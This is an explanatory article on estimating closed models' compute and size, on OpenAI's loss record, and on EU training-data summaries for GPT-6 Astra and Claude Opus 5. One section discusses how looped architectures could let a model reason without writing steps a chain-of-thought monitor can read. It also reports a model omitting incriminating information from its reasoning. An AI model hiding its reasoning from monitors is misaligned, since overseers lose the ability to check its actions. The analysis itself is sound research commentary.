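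Kahn describes the method as one that needs less computing power for each prompt. This can be true only indirectly, if a looped model does as well as a conventional model that takes more compute to run. *SMELT*, a paper from September 2026, tested this by running the middle half of a model's layers twice, narrowing the model to keep the compute per token about the same, and adding experts to bring the parameter count back up. It estimated from fitted curves that the looped design needs 6.8 to 18% less training compute to reach the same prediction error. That saving is useful but modest, which supports Raschka's view that Astra's strength comes mostly from better data and training recipes.

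### Parameters, compute and loops

The formula from the section on DeepSeek assumes that each active parameter does its work once per token. In a looped model, some do it several times:

training compute ≈ 6 × (parameters used once + passes × looped parameters) × tokens

About a quarter of Nanbeige's 3 billion parameters are in the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, leaving about 2.25 billion in the layers. The table below counts all of Ouro's parameters as looped, which is close enough.

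| Model | Passes | Operations per training token, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 2 | 6 × 3 billion = 18 billion | 6 × (0.75 + 2 × 2.25) billion ≈ 32 billion |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 4 | 6 × 2.6 billion ≈ 16 billion | 6 × 4 × 2.6 billion ≈ 62 billion |

Ouro has fewer parameters than Nanbeige but uses about twice as much arithmetic per token. Calculating its training compute from its size alone would give about a quarter of the true figure.

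Some designs have no fixed number of passes. In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), a small router assigns each token one, two or three passes, much as the router in an MoE model picks experts. The formula then requires the average number of passes per token during training, which only the developer can measure.

Looping also complicates estimates of a closed model's size. *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 paper that Raschka discusses, found that looping hardly changed how much information a model could store, though it improved multi-step maths. Bojie Li's method of counting remembered facts should therefore reflect the number of stored parameters, regardless of looping. An estimate based on output speed should count a looped layer's parameters once per pass, because a chip normally has to read them again each time. For a dense model that runs all its layers twice, the two estimates would differ by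 a factor of two even if both methods worked perfectly.

Pachocki's factor of two is hard to use for the same purpose, because OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's depth. SemiAnalysis reported 120 layers in 2023. If that was right, a token in Astra goes through between 60 and 240 steps. A depth of 240 steps could mean 240 separate layers, 120 layers run twice or 60 layers run four times. The 60-layer design might have a quarter of the parameters of the 240-layer one.

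### Could looping have made Astra harder to monitor?

Depth matters for monitoring because each layer works on the results of the one before. A model with 120 layers can do at most 120 sequential steps before it writes a token. It can then read that token and do 120 more, so a 1,000-token chain of thought allows 120,000 steps. A calculation that needs more than 120 sequential steps has to pass through the text, where a monitor might catch it.

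Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) and warned that new architectures could let models reason at length without writing anything down. Pachocki was a co-author, as was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who publicly challenged Pachocki's reply about Astra.

On this argument, Pachocki's figure is reassuring about Astra. If the depth is at most twice GPT-4's, the longest calculation the model can do without writing out steps has at most doubled, while a chain of thought can multiply it by thousands. The figure is less reassuring about later models, because a developer that runs its layers twice today can run them twenty times in the next model, and a card like this one would not show the change.

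Raschka doubts that looping explains the fall in monitorability. A looped model still produces an ordinary chain of thought, and the fall OpenAI found mostly coincides with shorter, less informative chains of thought. More capable models tend to write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, but Raschka doesn't think anyone would call Sol much less interpretable for that reason.

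This is a good argument against reading too much into length, but it doesn't explain everything OpenAI found. Making fewer mistakes doesn't obviously explain why a model would leave out incriminating information or get better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Looping could explain this, but so could post-training, for instance if the scoring accidentally takes the written reasoning into account.

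Separating these causes would take two models that differ only in whether they loop. *Full-bandwidth transformer*, a paper from August 2026, comes fairly close. The researchers gave a billion-parameter model a way to pass its internal state from one token to the next, and it solved maths problems with shorter chains of thought and no loss of accuracy. The chains were no longer shorter after the model was trained to follow instructions. The researchers didn't test whether the shorter reasoning was a less faithful account of what the model was doing, which is what matters for monitoring. OpenAI could run the comparison on Astra's own design.

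### "More than 100,000 GPUs"

OpenAI told reporters that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also put the number at about 100,000, according to Raschka, and named the chips as Grace Blackwell. This makes a rough calculation possible. Nvidia rates these chips at about 2,500 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The calculation below assumes that OpenAI got 35% of that, as DeepSeek did with V3, and the two durations are simply examples:

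- Speed: 100,000 × 2,500 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second
- 30 days: 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- 120 days: 9.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of Astra's compute. At 20% utilisation for 30 days, the result would be 1.3 × 10²⁶, and at 50% for 120 days it would be 1.3 × 10²⁷. OpenAI also didn't say whether all the chips ran throughout, or how many of them did pretraining. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which usually lowers utilisation.

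At the assumed speed, 100,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 32 hours, so Astra's training compute is far above it on any reasonable assumption. Astra also very likely took more compute than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, since even the 30-day example uses more than twenty times V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

As with Gemini, readers couldn't work out the model's size from a compute figure alone, and looping adds another unknown. A developer could use 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with 500 billion active parameters on 76 trillion tokens, but only about 38 trillion if the model ran all its layers twice.

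The figure is more useful for testing other claims. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them as saying that each major GPT number stood for "a 100x increment". Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Two such increments would bring GPT-6 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take 100,000 of these chips more than 70 years. OpenAI has either dropped the convention or counts better methods as well as more compute towards each increment.

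Raschka mentions reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac Minis and Mac Studios for reinforcement learning. The Macs ran the software that the model learned to use, while its parameters were probably on Nvidia chips elsewhere. The Macs are therefore part of the training set-up but add almost nothing to the FLOP count.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published its internal record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). No system card has included this record, which shows how badly each base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki wanted AI developers to agree on common limits based partly on this measure, and accepted that the record would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

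The calculation is simple. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the test text, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the results and reverses the sign:

loss = − (1/N) × Σ ln P(correct token)

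If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40%, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.92) ÷ 3 = 1.0. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

OpenAI measured it on its own internal code. That code isn't public, so a model can't do well by memorising it from the internet. OpenAI had used its codebase the same way in the GPT-4 report, and a staff member quoted in *GPT 4.5* joked that a model "is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

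KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main loss values and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The third column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Usable chains of thought |
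| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects "transformative" abilities |

The differences look small because they are per token. Over 100 tokens, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text about three million times as probable.

### The break in early 2026

METR, an independent group that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models over time (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

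OpenAI's record covers only 13 models, and METR left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens covered 5% more code each, a model with a true loss of 0.91 would score about 0.96, a difference equal to two years of progress at the old rate. The slow decline before 2026 could therefore be partly an artefact, but the tokenizer change came in 2024 and can't explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the whole shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

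The break may also have a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used computing power that had become available meanwhile. That would produce one steep drop, and the curve would flatten again when the backlog ran out. gw doesn't insist on this explanation but thinks METR should have treated it as the default. The timing fits well, and a few more models should show which view is right.

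### What a loss curve leaves out

Loss measures the model before post-training. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Pachocki also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower the loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

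In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base versions had the same loss. Capability among them still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75%. The result was similar whether loss was measured on code or web text. Ivanov was unsure whether it would hold for closed models.

METR noticed that the loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend in 2026, while two broader measures of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens.

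Loss values from different companies aren't comparable because each company tests on its own data, so a lower number at one of them doesn't mean a better model. Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The direction and steepness of each curve are more informative than its height.

For someone trying to work out how OpenAI built Astra, the largest gap is compute. Raschka would have liked to see loss plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. With dates alone, a fall in loss could come from a larger model, more tokens, better data, extra passes through the same layers or a more efficient training method. The GPT-4 report included a plot of loss against compute, but it scaled the compute so that GPT-4's was 1, which hid the real number.

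## Training summaries required by law: GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

OpenAI's system card for Astra has one sentence on training data, but EU law also required the company to publish a seven-page form about that data. Anthropic published the same form for Claude Opus 5, a closed model it released in July 2026. The forms contain few numbers, but every company has to answer the same questions, so readers can compare two closed models line by line, which is rarely possible with system cards.

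### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Article 53(1)(d) requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The duty applies to open-weight models such as Gemma as well as closed ones such as Astra.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that companies have to use. It covers data from every stage of training, including post-training, and has three parts: general information, a list of data sources, and the steps a company took to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. For the amount of data, the company ticks one of three bands:

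| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

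The form has no box for parameters, architecture or training compute, because the Commission designed it to help people exercise their legal rights. An author might want to know whether a company respects opt-outs, and a user might want to know whether private chats ended up in the training data. The Commission also wanted companies to be able to see when someone had distilled their models.

The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the EU had postponed its rules for some high-risk AI systems, but not this duty. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,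 whichever is higher.

The later deadline for older models may create a loophole. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the European think tank Open Future, warned that companies might describe new versions as updates to old models and so gain up to two more years.

### Fuller details for regulators, and California's law

The AI Act also requires companies to keep much more detailed technical documentation, including the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the compute and energy used in training. The Code of Practice, a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose models, includes a Model Documentation Form for recording these details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must use the template for the public summary.

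Model developers don't have to publish the documentation form, but they show it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build products on a model can get some of the information. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so each should have a document with its model's parameter count ready for the regulator. A figure that is "undisclosed" to the public may therefore still be available to some outsiders.

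California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. As *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains, it requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets, an idea that academics had promoted by comparing it to nutrition labels on food. Each summary must state, among other things, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and roughly how many data points there are. The law sets no standard form or fixed size bands, so summaries from different companies are harder to compare than the EU ones.

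| | EU public summary | Model Documentation Form | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Anyone | Authorities on request, and product builders in part | Anyone |
| Amount of data | One of three bands | A figure | A figure or a range |
| Parameters and training compute | No | Yes | No |
| Standard form | Yes | Yes | No |

### The two summaries side by side

OpenAI dated its summary 2 September 2026, the day before it released Astra. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) is dated 23 July, the day Anthropic released the model.

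| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model it modifies | None | "Not applicable" |
| Text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Over 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Over 1 million hours | "Not applicable" |
| Video | Over 1 million hours | "Not applicable" |
| Latest data | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Named public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
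| Crawler | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Main websites crawled | Types of site only | Types of site, and endings such as .com |
| Licences from rights holders | "Other" | Yes, for text and images |
| Other private datasets | Yes, for all four types of data | Yes, for text and images |
| User data from the model itself | No | Yes |
| User data from other products | Yes, for all four types of data | Yes, for text |
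| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and unnamed internal and third-party models | Unnamed language, vision-language and speech-to-text models, some of them internal |
| Other sources | Data created by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals | "Acquired physical texts" |

The Commission's template offers only "yes" and "no" on licences, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. OpenAI says it has broad partnerships, which may include access to non-public material, such as archives, and the right to show a partner's content in its products. Readers can't tell from this answer how much of Astra's training data came from such deals.

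### What the summaries add

OpenAI states in the EU summary that Astra isn't a fine-tune of an earlier model, so Astra can't be GPT-5.6 with more training. The system card's section on data and training doesn't settle this.

Readers can learn less from Anthropic's "not applicable" for Opus 5, because the template requires companies to name an earlier model only if it was already on the EU market. Anthropic could have built Opus 5 on a model it had never released and still given the same answer.

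OpenAI also says that three earlier generations of GPT generated some of Astra's training data, though the summary doesn't give the amount. This is consistent with its statement that Astra is a new model, because OpenAI trained new parameters on that data.

Anthropic's "acquired physical texts" are presumably printed books and other documents that it scanned. In a June 2025 copyright ruling, US judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Anthropic doesn't state in the summary whether it used those books for Opus 5, or how much text came from paper.

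### Why "more than 10 trillion tokens" says little

The top band for text has no upper limit, so V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion fall in the same band as Astra's undisclosed total. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters, is also in that band because it was trained on about 11 trillion tokens.

The band is also a poor guide to compute. SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train by the usual formula (6 × 3 billion × 11 trillion). The 30-day example for Astra's chips in the previous section came to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a thousand times as much. A model trained on exactly 10 trillion tokens would need about 167 billion active parameters to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Without the number of active parameters, a reader can't tell from the band whether a model reaches that threshold.

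The middle band is also very wide, since its top is ten thousand times its bottom.

The bands may not measure the same thing as the token counts in technical reports. The Commission asks for the size of the data after cleaning and before training, which suggests that repeated text counts only once. On this reading, a company that trained a model on the same 9 trillion tokens four times would still tick the middle band, even though it processed 36 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek did for V4-Pro.

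OpenAI writes that its disclosures on types and quantities of data apply to Astra and to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission requires an update if later training on new data would change the summary. OpenAI ticked the top band for all four types of data, so additional data could not change those answers.

### Audio, video and transcripts

The summaries suggest that OpenAI trained Astra on sound and video and that Anthropic used neither for Opus 5, though the actual difference may be smaller.

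OpenAI says that Astra produces text, and that the company used audiovisual material through captions, transcripts and other related text. At 12,000 tokens per hour of speech, the transcripts of a million hours of audio would be 12 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens, so a company can tick the top band for audio even if its transcripts are a tiny part of the training text.

Anthropic lists speech-to-text models among those that produced synthetic data for Opus 5. These models turn recordings into text, so Opus 5's training data probably includes some transcripts too. Anthropic may have counted them as text, while OpenAI counted its transcripts under audio and video. If so, the two companies reported similar material differently.

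### The latest date is not a knowledge cutoff

OpenAI writes that Astra's training data includes "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". Its developer documentation gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, more than three months earlier. Both dates can be right, because the August date shows only when OpenAI obtained its newest data, which may have been a small batch.

Content can be much older than its collection date. If a company bought a 1990s newspaper archive in August 2026, the collection date would be August 2026. OpenAI also reports that its web crawling for Astra ended in May, so anything it collected from June to August came from another source, possibly user data, synthetic data or tasks written by professionals for post-training. None of these would necessarily teach the model much about events that summer.

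Anthropic writes that it collected "some data" for Opus 5 up to July 2026, the month it released the model. A user who takes this as a knowledge cutoff might expect Opus 5 to know about events in June or July, but it may well not.

The start date of OpenAI's crawling period is also odd. OpenAI lists GPTBot as its crawler and gives the period as about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023. The summary doesn't explain the date. OpenAI may have given the age of the oldest pages, or included pages that another organisation had collected.

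### Yes and no on user data

The form has two yes-or-no questions about users: whether the company trained the model on "user interactions with the AI model", and whether it used data from its other services or products. OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, while Anthropic answered yes to both.

OpenAI states in the explanation of its second answer that it may use interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, to train models including Astra, so the two companies' answers don't show that only Anthropic trained on its users' chats. OpenAI probably took "the AI model" to mean Astra itself. The public couldn't have used Astra before OpenAI trained it, so on that reading the answer is no. Anthropic probably took the question to cover its earlier models as well, or had its own staff in mind, since it mentions using data from employees who worked with internal versions.

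The Commission's instructions support the broader reading because they refer to interactions with a company's "AI models" in the plural. But the question uses the singular, so OpenAI's answer is defensible.

The explanations differ on user chats in a way that the boxes don't show. OpenAI describes using chats subject to users' settings and opt-outs, which suggests that it may use them unless someone objects. Anthropic writes that it may use chats if someone sends feedback or otherwise chooses to allow it. OpenAI also lists text, images, video and audio from users, while Anthropic lists only text.

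### Missing names

The Commission requires companies to name each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets used for a given type of data. If a company used 20 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, it would not have to name a dataset with 500 billion tokens, which is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Even under this rule, the two summaries should name more datasets than they do. OpenAI reports using public datasets of images, audio and video, but names only Common Crawl, which it lists for text. If no image dataset made up more than 3% of the total, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets at 3% each add up to only 99%. The same would be true for audio and video. That is possible, but OpenAI more likely left out some names. Anthropic also mentions public image datasets without naming any.

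Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and publishes a new collection every month or two. Neither company says which collections it used. If they did, a website's owner could look up which of the site's pages were in them, although filtering might have removed those pages before training.

The Commission requires each company to list the top 10% of domain names, such as "example.com", that it crawled itself, ranked by amount of content. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic provides this list. OpenAI lists types of site, including patent databases, legal resources and document-sharing services. Anthropic also lists types, including technical documentation and maths sites, and adds that it crawled addresses ending in .com, .org and .net.

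The Commission's wording may have encouraged this, because its explanatory notice describes the list as being "in a summarised narrative form", and a company could argue that types of site are enough. The form's instructions are much clearer, though, and even suggest attaching the list as a downloadable file. The notice also recommends that companies voluntarily tell rights holders, on request, whether they used a particular website.

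The companies are clearer about their crawlers. They have a second reason to identify them, because companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to publishing information about which crawlers they use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). A website owner who knows the names GPTBot and ClaudeBot can block these crawlers from collecting pages in future.

### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade these summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the research.

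The evaluation divides the form into 242 checks, with separate ones for details such as a company's name and its contact information. An evaluator gives each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the result by a weight for importance. The weighted results produce two overall scores, each with a letter grade. The transparency score covers whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score covers whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

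In January 2026, the team searched for summaries from large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found none. It graded four summaries from smaller organisations, along with a similar document that Microsoft had published for its model Phi-4. The summary for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. In answer to one question about data sources, Microsoft had written that it follows "all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

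The large companies were slow to follow. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries. By the time enforcement began in August, many more had appeared. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries, of which it had graded 38, and about 20 models that it thought should have had one. A later count in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 summaries and 46 missing ones. It includes these grades:

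| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

These grades cover only the EU summary, which is mainly about where the data came from. DeepSeek-V4 got a low grade even though DeepSeek disclosed far more about V4's design than OpenAI did about Astra's.

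### How far to trust the grades

AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), the lab's page on an earlier OpenAI model, explains each score. GPT-5.5 scored 93% for transparency on synthetic and other data, partly because OpenAI named models that generated synthetic data. For usefulness, it scored only 8% on public datasets, because OpenAI named just Common Crawl, and 24% on crawled data, because OpenAI didn't properly list the main websites. Astra's summary has the same two weaknesses.

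The scoring favours developers with simple data. A company that crawls no websites and uses no user data can answer "no" in those sections and get full marks for transparency, as Apertus did for crawled, private and user data. OpenAI and Anthropic use nearly every kind of source, so they have far more questions to answer and can lose points on more of them. The team also treats optional fields as compulsory, so a company that met only the legal minimum would score below 100%.

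Some of the arithmetic doesn't match the published method either. Blankvoort and colleagues write that the overall scores are averages of the section scores, but GPT-5.5's eight usefulness scores average 58% and the overall score is 48%. The lab probably adds up the points from all the checks, which gives longer sections more weight. That would be reasonable, but readers should treat the letter grades as rough guides.

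Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't tested the framework with authors, regulators or others who might use the summaries. One person scored each document and a second checked the work, and they recorded no disagreements. Having two people score each document separately would have better tested whether the grades are repeatable.

The lab's more specific criticisms don't depend on the scoring. In August, it reported that no company had listed the websites it crawled. It also objected to vague wording, such as saying that a company "may" use a filter, because readers can't tell whether the company used it. OpenAI uses similar wording in Astra's summary, writing that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and automated classifiers.

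Some summaries are also hard to find. OpenAI linked to its summaries from a general help page on the AI Act, and the lab says it came across Anthropic's page almost by accident. The Commission requires companies to publish the summary wherever they distribute the model.

A missing summary can also leave gaps in the summaries of other models. OpenAI names GPT-5.6 as a source of synthetic data for Astra. In its later count, the lab found a summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6 but none for the Sol or Terra versions. In its August post, the lab accepted that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if Luna is Sol's base model.

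### Trade secrets and the companies' replies

The Commission chose not to require many details because the law obliges it to protect trade secrets. The amount of detail it asks for depends on the source. Companies give the most information about public datasets, which anyone can already download. They give very little about licensed data, since the rights holders already know about the deals. They have to name other private datasets only if the public already knows about them. The Commission also did not ask for the exact mix of sources.

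The argument for secrecy is strongest for that mix, because finding a good one can take many expensive experiments and a competitor could copy it at once. Even DeepSeek, which revealed much of V4's design, didn't publish its mix. The argument is weaker for which version of Common Crawl a company used, since Common Crawl is public and popular with developers. A list of crawled websites falls in between, because it could help a competitor find good sources. But the Commission considered trade secrets when it decided to require that list, so secrecy isn't a strong reason for a company to leave it out.

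Open Future thinks the Commission conceded too much. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* objected that the template accepts broad ranges instead of precise figures, and that major companies weren't meeting even this lower standard. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, makes a different criticism of both the EU and California rules, arguing that a description of what is in a dataset doesn't reveal the practices, standards and reasons that shaped it. In Astra's summary, for example, OpenAI writes that it filtered text "for quality and safety", but doesn't say what it considered good quality or how much it threw away.

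The companies have said little in public about these criticisms. Blankvoort and colleagues report that in January 2026 Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv they were working to understand the requirements, while Mistral didn't reply. The team behind Apertus, however, confirmed the problems the researchers had found and said it would take them into account in its next summary.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.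 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published a training summary or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. She didn't name the developers.

The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly and ask for corrections. It won't check whether a particular book or article was in the training data, so an author who wants to know may still have to go to court. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering.

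## OLMo 3 and DeepSeek-R1: post-training described step by step

The EU forms cover where a developer's data came from, but not what the developer did with it. Two open-weight releases from 2025 provide much of the missing information about post-training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, published almost everything it used to make OLMo 3, including the data. DeepSeek published the weights and the recipe for its reasoning model R1, but not the data.

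### What full disclosure contains

OLMo 3 is a family of dense models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list what Ai2 released with them:

- the training text itself, including 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for mid-training
- the larger pool of 9 trillion tokens from which Ai2 selected the pretraining text
- the datasets for every stage of post-training
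- checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training
- the code for cleaning data, training and testing, along with the training logs

Ai2's announcements from August to November 2026 include no newer OLMo language model, though in October Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large MoE models.

Anyone can count the tokens in OLMo 3's published data, but only DeepSeek can count V4's. According to the OLMo 3 report, the 7B model trained on all 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens in the headline figure, but Ai2 stopped the 32B model at 5.5 trillion.

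Ai2 also gives enough detail to compare calculated GPU hours with actual usage. At the 32B model's normal speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 780,000 GPU hours. The run occupied 512 chips for 9.5 days and 1,024 chips for another 35, or about 977,000 GPU hours, and crashes caused part of the difference. Multiplying a typical rate by the token count, as DeepSeek probably did for V3, would have given a figure 20% too low for this run.

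### The three stages of OLMo 3 Think

Ai2 made several models from the same base. OLMo 3 Think is the one that writes a chain of thought before it answers, and the figures below are for its 32B version.

For **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, Ai2 used about 2.25 million examples, each with a prompt, a chain of thought and an answer. It took most of the prompts from existing public collections and generated the responses with other companies' models, mostly Alibaba's QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 generated many of the chat and safety responses. Ai2 then ran the code against tests and discarded answers that failed.

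There are many more examples than distinct questions. About 753,000 of the examples come from one maths collection that repeats each problem sixteen times with different solutions, so they cover only about 47,000 problems.

**Preference tuning.** The model next learned from 200,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, through a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, the training software calculates a margin:

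margin = ln(P_new(better) ÷ P_old(better)) − ln(P_new(worse) ÷ P_old(worse))

P_old is the probability the model assigned to an answer before this stage, and P_new is the probability it assigns now. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the margin is ln 2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.4. Training increases the margin, but its effect weakens as the margin grows.

Ai2 used Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B to write the better answer in each pair and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B to write the worse one. It tested these pairs on a 7B model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT on the better answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ai2's explanation is that the model had already learned from stronger answers, so copying these made it worse, but it still learned something from the contrast between good and bad answers.

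The last stage, **reinforcement learning (RL)**, used about 105,000 prompts. For maths, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For code, it runs tests. For instructions such as a word limit, it checks whether the response complies. Ai2 calls this RL with verifiable rewards, but a fifth of the prompts are general chat, which no program can check this way. Qwen 3 32B scores those responses from 0 to 1.

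### What each stage added

Ai2 tested the model after every stage. It later extended the RL run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as OLMo 3.1 Think.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL (OLMo 3) | After longer RL (OLMo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
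| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO helped most with programming and chat, and RL helped most with following precise instructions. By the end of the longer RL run, the model had lost all the chat gains it had made from DPO.

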